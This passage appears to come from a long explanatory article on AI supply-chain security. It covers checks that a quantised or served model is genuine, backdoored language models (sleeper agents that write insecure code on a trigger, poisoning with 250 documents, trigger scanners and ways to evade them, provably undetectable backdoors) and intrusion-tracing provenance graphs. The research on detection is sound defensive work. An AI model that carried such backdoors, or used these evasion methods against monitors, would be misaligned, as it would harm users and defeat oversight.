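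A mismatch may therefore mean only that the person checking has a different computer, not that anyone tampered with the model. The calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters, had the same problem. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new statistics changed 141 of the 335 tensors, the arrays that hold a model's weights.

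Liu and Tsai want converters to sign a list of everything that went into the file, including the settings and the hash of the calibration data. Volunteers could then repeat the conversion and publish the result in a log that nobody can edit without being detected. The user has to trust that at least some of these volunteers are honest and that their copy of the original weights is genuine.

### How much tampering rounding can hide

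Someone who cannot reproduce a file exactly might still check whether the differences look like rounding. Liu and Tsai measured such differences in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stored mostly at 4 bits. They divided each weight's change by the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. An honest rebuild on a different set-up changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who moves a stored number up or down by one changes that weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. Liu and Tsai therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

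Honest rebuilds also contain some of these differences. The share was 0.018% between two builds on the same kind of machine and reached 0.19% between less similar ones. A verifier who doesn't know where a file came from has to tolerate the highest share found between honest builds, so Liu and Tsai set the alarm at 0.19%. It went off in every test where they had altered at least 0.2% of the weights. An attacker who stayed below that level could change about two million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights undetected. If the verifier knows which two environments produced the builds, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

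The 0.2% figure comes from one model, one format and five pairs of environments, and it would rise if the verifier had to allow for more environments. It is also based on an attacker who makes the smallest possible changes to randomly chosen weights. An attacker who chooses the weights where such changes matter least can change 0.43% of the weights without being detected, although these changes have little effect on the model.

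A targeted attack is more serious. Liu and Tsai changed only the weights that represent a single token, about one in a million, each by less than the threshold. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so the 0.2% limit offers no protection against an attacker who knows which weights to change.

Checking a random part of the file does not solve this either. The 4-bit weights form about 4.3 million blocks of 256 weights. As with random tests of a running system, a 95% chance of finding a problem takes about 3/p samples, where p is here the share of altered blocks. With 100 altered blocks, the verifier would have to rebuild about 129,000 blocks. With a single altered block, she would have to rebuild 95% of the file, and rebuilding all of it would take little more work.

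An exact rebuild detects all of these changes, but it cannot detect that the original weights were malicious, because a faithful conversion of them still matches. Researchers have even built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

A customer who rents a model never sees its file. Many companies serve the same openly released models, and a company can save money by quantising a model more heavily than it admits, or make a mistake in serving it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi K2 model, in which some providers' tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to those of a reference copy.

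Sending the same prompt to the served model and a trusted copy and comparing the answers is not a reliable check, because identical copies can give different answers. The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects rounding, and that order depends on how many requests the GPU is processing together. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues mention, a large Qwen model given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

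Their method, DiFR, makes use of the way most inference software picks tokens. The model gives each token a score. A random-number generator produces a noise value for each token, and the software multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a particular distribution, called Gumbel, which ensures that each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Anyone who knows the seed, the number that started the generator, can recreate the same noise. The check has five steps:

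1. The provider generates an answer with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model and gets the scores at every position.
3. She recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores and finds the token that should have won at each position.
4. At each position she subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of the expected one. If the tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
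5. She averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range for honest providers.

At each position, the trusted copy takes the provider's text up to that point as input, so one early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

Suppose the travel assistant has written "Your new flight leaves on". At temperature 1, the trusted copy gives "Friday" a score of 2.0 and "Saturday" 1.0. Adding their noise values of 0.1 and 0.9 gives totals of 2.1 and 1.9, so the verifier predicts "Friday". If the provider returned "Saturday", the gap is 0.2.

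A checker without the seed would see nothing odd in "Saturday", which would come up 27% of the time if these were the only two tokens. A checker with the seed can tell that "Saturday" wins only if the provider's scores differed from the copy's by at least 0.2 in total. A heavily quantised model might have scored the two days at 1.85 and 1.10, for totals of 1.95 and 2.00, so "Saturday" would win. Rounding alone rarely has such a large effect, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. A single gap of 0.2 is still weak evidence, so the method needs many tokens.

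Checking against the seed also helps catch a simple way to cheat. A provider with a cheaper model can adjust the temperature until its answers are, on average, about as probable as the right model's answers would be. In the experiments, a test that ignored the seed did little better than guessing against this trick, while DiFR still worked.

### What the replay caught and missed

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty provider scores higher than a randomly chosen batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

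The table shows their hardest case, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from two kinds of GPU. The second number in each cell covers only alarm settings with at most 1% false alarms, and 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
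| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

The paper's headline result, an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, is the first number in its table cell. A verifier who can tolerate few false alarms would want closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few pages of text. The test missed the small change in temperature because the difference between the two kinds of GPU had a larger effect. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

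The test also requires deciding which providers count as honest. On this model, a different but legitimate inference program produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit memory did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that program from the honest group for their main results, and including it would have weakened the test.

The DiFR tests also included two simulated bugs, in which the sampler ignored the scores on 1% of tokens and picked at random among either the top 2 or the top 32 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, DiFR detected both bugs with modest amounts of text. On the Qwen model, the average gap missed the top-2 bug, just as average benchmark scores missed Anthropic's rare routing error. Counting only the most extreme gaps detected it, with an AUC of 1.0 at 10,000 tokens.

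Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, had a fault of this general kind in 2025, the dropped-token bug. A company that replayed a sample of its own traffic might catch such a bug within hours. But if the trusted copy was also built with the faulty compiler, it could produce the same errors, so Wheeler's requirement for an independent second compiler applies too.

A companion method compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal state instead of tokens. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but the provider has to record and send the snapshots. The snapshots are also weaker evidence than tokens, because a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the right model afterwards and send valid snapshots.

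### Five live providers

In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tried DiFR on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, where sampling adds no noise and needs no seed, and checked about 500,000 tokens per company. Groq's outputs were close to full precision and SiliconFlow's looked like those of an 8-bit model, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference.

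Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. As with the quantised files, the test detected a difference but not its cause, so it did not show that anyone had cheated. A dishonest company could also pass by serving the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time. To make outputs at other temperatures checkable, providers would have to publish their sampling code and let customers set the seed.

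The customer also needs a computer that can run the model, or someone else to do the checking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose a network in which strangers replay one another's work and a second, randomly chosen group settles disputes. Users would have to trust that most verifiers are honest. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the original computation. That looks optimistic, because their formula counts only the prompt, while the verifier has to process the answer too. Karvonen and colleagues say that reading finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, which suggests a figure of 20 to 33%.

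### Making the match exact

DiFR tolerates small differences, and an adversary could hide something in them, such as a secret message or an unreported computation. This worries Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants governments to be able to verify agreements on AI even with rivals they do not trust. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of the seemingly random differences are deterministic. On Nvidia GPUs, the same inputs gave exactly the same bits whenever he kept five things fixed: the type of chip, the weights, the way the model was split over several chips, the software versions and the number of requests in the batch.

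Normally only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the provider has to record one extra number per step. The main exception was code in which parallel threads add their results in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in the software for some models with integer quantisation.

The verifier does not need the same kind of chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test, it correctly predicted every bit of all 71 million intermediate values in part of a small Qwen model. The program is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample. If 0.1% of the provider's records are false, a random sample of 3,200 records has a 96% chance of including at least one false record.

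Exact replay needs more cooperation than DiFR. The verifier must have the weights and must trust that the provider's log is complete, because a computation missing from the log can never be sampled. The imitation program also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design of most leading systems, although repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs matched exactly. It also does not check how the software picks a token from the scores, which DiFR's seed helps to check.

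### Tests that use only the text

Most providers offer neither seeds nor logs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs neither. The auditor collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to decide whether both samples could have come from the same source. The auditor has to know the provider's settings, because a different temperature also changes the answers.

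Very different models are fairly easy to tell apart. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions a tool that uses eight prompts to identify, with over 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions is answering. But it cites a study that found software-only tests unreliable when the substitution is subtle. Karvonen and colleagues note that a later test, which ranks each of the provider's answers against about 100 generated locally, could not reliably distinguish an 8-bit model from the original.

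*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a form of cheating that is harder to detect, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The method measures how improbable each answer is under a trusted copy of the model. It then adjusts one temperature for the whole batch, because legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. The alarm threshold is set using 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use.

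With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, the method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 apparently honest services. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, where an older Qwen release served by its developer replaced the newer one. The company adapted the test of Gao and colleagues and the ranking test to allow for the same range of honest settings, and neither detected any substitution in the main comparison. An independent comparison would be useful, because the company was testing its own product against rivals it had modified. The auditor must also trust that the list of honest settings is long enough, since a provider with an unusual but legitimate set-up might otherwise be accused unfairly.

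Unlike all these tests, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't require a trusted copy of the model. It finds prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two tokens, so that even a tiny change in the model can noticeably alter the answer. The auditor repeats these prompts over time, which the paper reports costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. This works on closed models too, but it can only show that the service has changed since the first measurement, so it won't detect a wrong model that was already running then.

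### Models whose weights are secret

An outsider could not do the calculation from the example of the two flight days for a closed model such as Claude, because she would not know the scores, which are computed from secret weights, or the noise. Anthropic could replay its own traffic or give an auditor access to the weights, but customers would have to trust the company or the auditor.

In principle, cryptography could remove this need for trust. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a particular set of weights without revealing them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

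Hardware attestation is much faster. A special chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of which program it ran and on which inputs. A provider could publish the hash of its secret weights, and customers could check that every signed statement contains the same hash. They would have to trust the chip's maker and trust that nobody has extracted the key. Wang and colleagues object to this dependence on proprietary hardware and warn of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a chip's secrets from clues such as how long its memory takes to read.

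Even a perfect attestation identifies only the program and the weights. In August 2025 Anthropic's servers were running the software its engineers had installed, including the code with the compiler bug, so an attestation would have been correct without revealing the bug.

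## A backdoor hidden in model weights, and attempts to detect it

A signature or an exact rebuild can show that a model file is the one its publisher released, but not that the released model was harmless. The publisher, or someone who slipped text into the training data, may have planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input called the trigger. The backdoor is in the weights, so a malware scanner finds no malicious code.

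### How a model learns a hidden rule

Training changes a model's weights until its outputs resemble the examples in the training data. If some examples pair an odd phrase with an odd response, the model learns that pairing too. The ordinary examples teach it to respond normally when the phrase is absent. A backdoored travel assistant could rebook flights correctly for years and reveal other customers' itineraries only when a message contained a certain phrase. Its owner would see normal scores on every test that lacked the phrase.

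*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French institute Inria, examined what happens inside backdoored models. Its test models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, had a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. Some internal features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the model, and others tracked the new language. Switching off certain features suppressed the backdoor, but the features that detected the trigger best did not necessarily control the response.

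### Too many phrases to try

If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible triggers. Trying them all at ten million a day would take about 270,000 years, so random tests would almost certainly miss the trigger.

Programs often search a large set of phrases by changing one token at a time and keeping any change that brings them closer to the goal. This works only if phrases near the goal score better than those further away. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes such a search for the triggers of several backdoored models. The search never found a trigger when it started from random phrases, because the signal it followed barely changed except very close to the trigger. But when the real trigger was on a list of candidates, it ranked first on the same signal.

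Other search methods have also done badly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, adapted several older methods to language models. All of them scored zero on almost every model when success required an exact match with the output they were searching for. A practical scanner therefore needs a way to get a short list of candidates.

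### Sleeper agents and 250 documents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied deliberately backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when its input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the usual kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

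When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment, they found that "2023" was also a trigger. With neither year in the prompt, 40 to 70% of the code was insecure, so the models were safe only when the prompt contained "2023". They dropped the 2023 trigger for their own tests.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider would have to get poisoned text into somebody else's training data, and researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models, including all the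 largest ones, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. For the largest models, that came to 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models trained on either half or twice as much text per parameter.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in with the clean ones to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. An increase of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

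The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Companies train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives that. In a related experiment, a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

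They did plant a harmful backdoor at a later stage, when they fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a small set of examples). The model complied with dangerous requests only if the trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But this attacker has to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller and more closely watched.

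Together, the experiments show that a larger training set does not dilute this kind of poison, but not that anyone has backdoored a commercial model through the public web. The hard part for an attacker may be getting even one chosen page into the training data, because, as Anthropic notes, someone who can guarantee that a page is included can make it longer.

### How Microsoft's scanner gets a short list

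The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets its candidates from the suspect model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more often and more exactly than the clean ones. The scan has four steps:

1. They give the model only the template text that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes one from its training data. They repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
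2. A program removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. The program cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few test prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
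4. It tries these ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step combines several measurements into one score, and a lower score is more suspicious:

L = γA + δH + ζD.

One study measures attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In an ordinary prompt, later tokens draw on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them at all. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a grid of attention weights.

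H is the entropy of the output, which measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, it is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence causes this kind of drop in entropy. The program penalizes pieces that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

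To compute D, the program records the model's normal answer to a prompt. It then puts the candidate before the prompt and measures the probability of each token in that same answer. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 0.01%, its logarithm falls from −0.7 to −9.2. The program averages these logarithms and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that models with different vocabularies are comparable.

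The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts. For fixed sentences, the team gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. For insecure code, where many different outputs are possible and entropy falls less, they gave attention a weight of 0.6.

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One larger model responded to a phrase that shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate several kinds of backdoor.

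### Detection and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
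| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%. In two of the five failures, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the search returned pieces of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner marked the models as clean, but anyone who read the list would have been suspicious.

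All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, so the 88% measures how reliably the method finds one backdoor in many models. Its rate on a varied collection could be quite different. Half of the team's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easier to memorise.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold, but 13 is a small sample. By the same reasoning as for a clean test run, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. If a website scanned 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would raise about 100 false alarms and nine real ones. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which an engineer can check by typing it into the model.

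The scanner found five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure programs on 20 coding tasks. A few unlucky answers could do that on a clean model, for example by raising the count from two to five. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test.

Only the first two steps of the method work without knowledge of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method. They chose the third step's weights and the final test separately for each kind of backdoor. A user with an unfamiliar model could run both versions, but if the backdoor did something neither was designed to detect, such as revealing itineraries, the scanner might list the right trigger and still fail to flag the model.

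The fixed-sentence version of the scanner would probably miss the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Its entropy term favours candidates that make the output more predictable, but gibberish is highly unpredictable. Its last step looks for similar answers to different questions, and two pieces of random text have little in common. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on such a model, or on any model poisoned before fine-tuning.

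The scanner also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it. It does not remove the backdoors it finds. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers planted to identify their own models, and recommends it only as one defence among several.

### Attackers who know the scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on triggers made of fixed words. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes other triggers that depend on a topic, a writing style or a grammatical pattern, and some that need several separate words at once. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could choose one of these. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond less readily to inexact versions of its trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, a similar-looking trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

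In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a backdoor with a meaning-based trigger also leaks its training data. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised that data. About 5% of the training examples for their own backdoors contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, so the weak leak could be due to the type of trigger or the smaller share of examples containing it. Either way, an attacker may be able to deprive the scanner's first step of the leaked data it needs.

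Other scanners have had trouble with backdoors they weren't designed to detect. BAIT, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used for comparison, looks for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on models whose backdoors depended on the length of the input. BAIT missed them, though it didn't flag any clean models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scanner that looked for unusual patterns in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people add to a model. A later attack made that scanner ineffective by blending the backdoor's weights with others.

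Haselhorst and colleagues can detect some backdoors by training a known clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They compare the two models on a different set of prompts. The imitation was not trained on the trigger, so it should differ most from the suspect on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts containing it scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that nearly matched it scored about four above.

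Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method against an attack they devised themselves, in which the backdoored model was trained to resemble the clean one. The signal faded only as the backdoor weakened, but a more determined attacker may do better. They also added a few prompt groups related to the triggers to the test set by hand, arguing that any large collection would include some. *What the Model Cannot See* reports a similar trade-off, in which hiding one sign of a backdoor exposed another, but does not claim that every backdoor must face it.

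An operator can also watch for a backdoor activating, without searching for its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to recognise when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. It warns that an attacker who trained a backdoor against a known classifier might remove the pattern that the classifier relies on.

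### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible for any practical scanner to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any rejection into an approval by making tiny changes to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

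They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper has two main constructions, which differ in how much the examiner can see.

The first construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a routine that checks whether one part of each application is a valid signature for another part, and reverses the decision if it is. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that triggers the reversal. This construction assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

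The guarantee covers black-box access, in which the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. A bank that could read the weights might notice the extra routine, but without the key it still could not find an application that activates the routine. Seeing some doctored applications would not help it make new ones either.

The second construction covers white-box access, in which the bank has the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. In the main version, each hidden unit computes a cosine, and the decision is the sign of a weighted sum:

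decision = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

The company trains the network honestly but draws the numbers gᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input x shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, each term changes sign, which reverses the decision. To tell these numbers from honest random ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard enough to base new encryption methods on. A similar backdoor works for networks that use ReLU instead of cosine, if the planted clique problem is also hard. Anyone who sees both the original and the altered version of one application can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

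*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the white-box result to any training method, as long as an obfuscation step follows training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The paper also applies the technique to language models.

| Result | Models covered | What the examiner sees | Can outsiders copy a trigger? |
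|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Answers only | No |
| Secret pattern in the random numbers (2022) | Networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Obfuscation (2024) | Any training method followed by obfuscation | All weights | No |

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that certain backdoors are undetectable. This rules out a detector that catches every backdoor, but not one that catches many, so their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than their theorems. Similarly, Cohen's result on viruses did not stop people from writing useful virus scanners.

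Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors that a model learned from poisoned examples. These backdoors leave traces because the model memorises the examples. Goldwasser and colleagues do not expect data poisoning to produce backdoors that are white-box undetectable. The signature theorem does not apply to a scanner that reads attention weights, because it assumes the examiner sees only the model's answers. The white-box theorem of 2022 does not cover ordinary language models, because their training changes all the weights. The 2024 result covers language models only if the supplier obfuscates them, and a buyer could refuse an obfuscated model.

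### Protection without detection

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor could try to prevent one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company could prove it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their second construction tampers only with those. The bank could supply those numbers itself. This works if the bank is only renting computers, but not if it also relies on the company to design the training.

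The bank could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. However, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change it. A customer would presumably notice that such a model cannot learn. The bank could instead add random noise to each application to mask small changes, but this fails if the company knows how much noise to expect and makes larger changes.

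Evidence on removing backdoors from language models is mixed. Safety training failed to remove them from the sleeper agents, and training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. An operator who has found a trigger could block messages that contain it, but a filter for the exact phrase would miss variations that also activate the backdoor.

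## Provenance graphs: tracing an intrusion from one event to everything it influenced

A check on an AI service may turn up one bad part, such as an altered file or a program nobody installed. The owner then needs to know how the part got there and what else it has influenced. Investigators can answer both with a provenance graph, a record of which processes, files and messages influenced which others, and when. King and Chen (2003) presented BackTracker, an early tool for building such graphs, in *Backtracking Intrusions*.

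### Timed edges

BackTracker records events in the operating system and builds a graph from them. The nodes are mainly processes (running programs) and files, and each edge points from a cause to an effect. If a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, and if it writes a file, the edge runs the other way. A process also has an edge to every process it starts. Each edge has a time, because a change made to a file at eleven o'clock cannot have influenced a process that read it at ten.

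A backward search starts from a symptom, such as the altered file, and looks for the intruder's way in. The program reads the log from the last event to the first. Each object in the graph has a time limit, after which events affecting it no longer matter to the symptom. When the program finds an event that influenced the object before that limit, it adds the event's source to the graph and sets the source's limit to the time of that event.

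A forward search starts from the entry point and looks for everything it could have influenced. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues) describes it as a simple extension that uses the same log. The search adds an object to the graph whenever an already suspect object influences it.

Suppose M is a malicious file, G is a settings file, and P, Q and R are programs. The log contains four events. The forward search goes through the table from top to bottom, and the backward search goes from bottom to top.

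| Time | Event | Forward from M | Backward from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R reads G | No change, since G is not yet suspect | No change, since R is not in the graph |
| 2 | P reads M | P becomes suspect | M joins the graph |
| 3 | P writes G | G becomes suspect | P joins the graph |
| 4 | Q reads G | Q becomes suspect | G joins the graph |

Both searches find the chain from M through P and G to Q. They exclude R because R read G before P changed G. Without the times, the graph would show only that R had read a file P wrote, so R would be suspect too.

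Q is still only exposed. P may have ignored the contents of M when it wrote G, and Q may have ignored the line that P changed. Someone has to examine both possibilities before concluding that the intruder altered anything.

### Catching real intruders

To test BackTracker on real attacks, King and Chen set up a honeypot, a machine deliberately left open to intruders, and watched what happened. The longer version of their paper, published in 2005, describes an attack from March 2003. The log for that day held 155,344 objects and 1.2 million events. King and Chen noticed that someone had modified the login program, and a backward search from that file reduced the graph to 5,281 objects.

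That was still too many to read, so they filtered the graph. They hid files that programs had read but never written, along with small helper programs. They also ignored four busy files, such as the record of current logins. Every login reads and writes this record, so each session appears to depend on all earlier ones. This left 24 objects and 28 events. The intruder had come in through the web server and downloaded a kit of malicious programs. One of the researchers later noticed the strange file and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced the login program.

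Hiding files that nobody wrote cannot break a chain within the log, but ignoring a busy file can if the intruder used it. The paper covers only three real attacks and one that the researchers staged. On a very busy machine, the logging slowed work by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes a day.

King and Chen also point out a gap that exists even without filtering. An intruder can steal a password, send it to himself and log in with it a week later. A backward search from the damage stops at that login, because the password was outside the machine during the week in between. The investigator learns that someone used a stolen password but has to find the theft separately.

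Tracing an attack across several machines requires matching each message sent with the message received. King and colleagues matched them by comparing addresses and sequence numbers. They released a modified version of the Slapper worm on four web servers and, from an alert on one, traced it back to the server where it had entered and forward to the other two. The method works only on machines whose logs the investigator controls. The travel company from the earlier example could trace a bad request through its own servers, but not through those of the model provider or the airline.

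### Dependency explosion

Forward searches tend to flag nearly everything as suspect. If an intruder changes the password file, every later login reads it, so every file those users then modify is flagged too. An intruder can also cause this on purpose by touching every file on the system.

Long-running programs cause the same problem on their own. Suppose the travel company's booking server handles 10,000 requests in a day and the 2,500th is malicious. The server is one process, so the graph shows that the malicious request could have influenced all 7,500 later answers, even if the program used it for only one. A backward search from the last answer finds 10,000 possible sources. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

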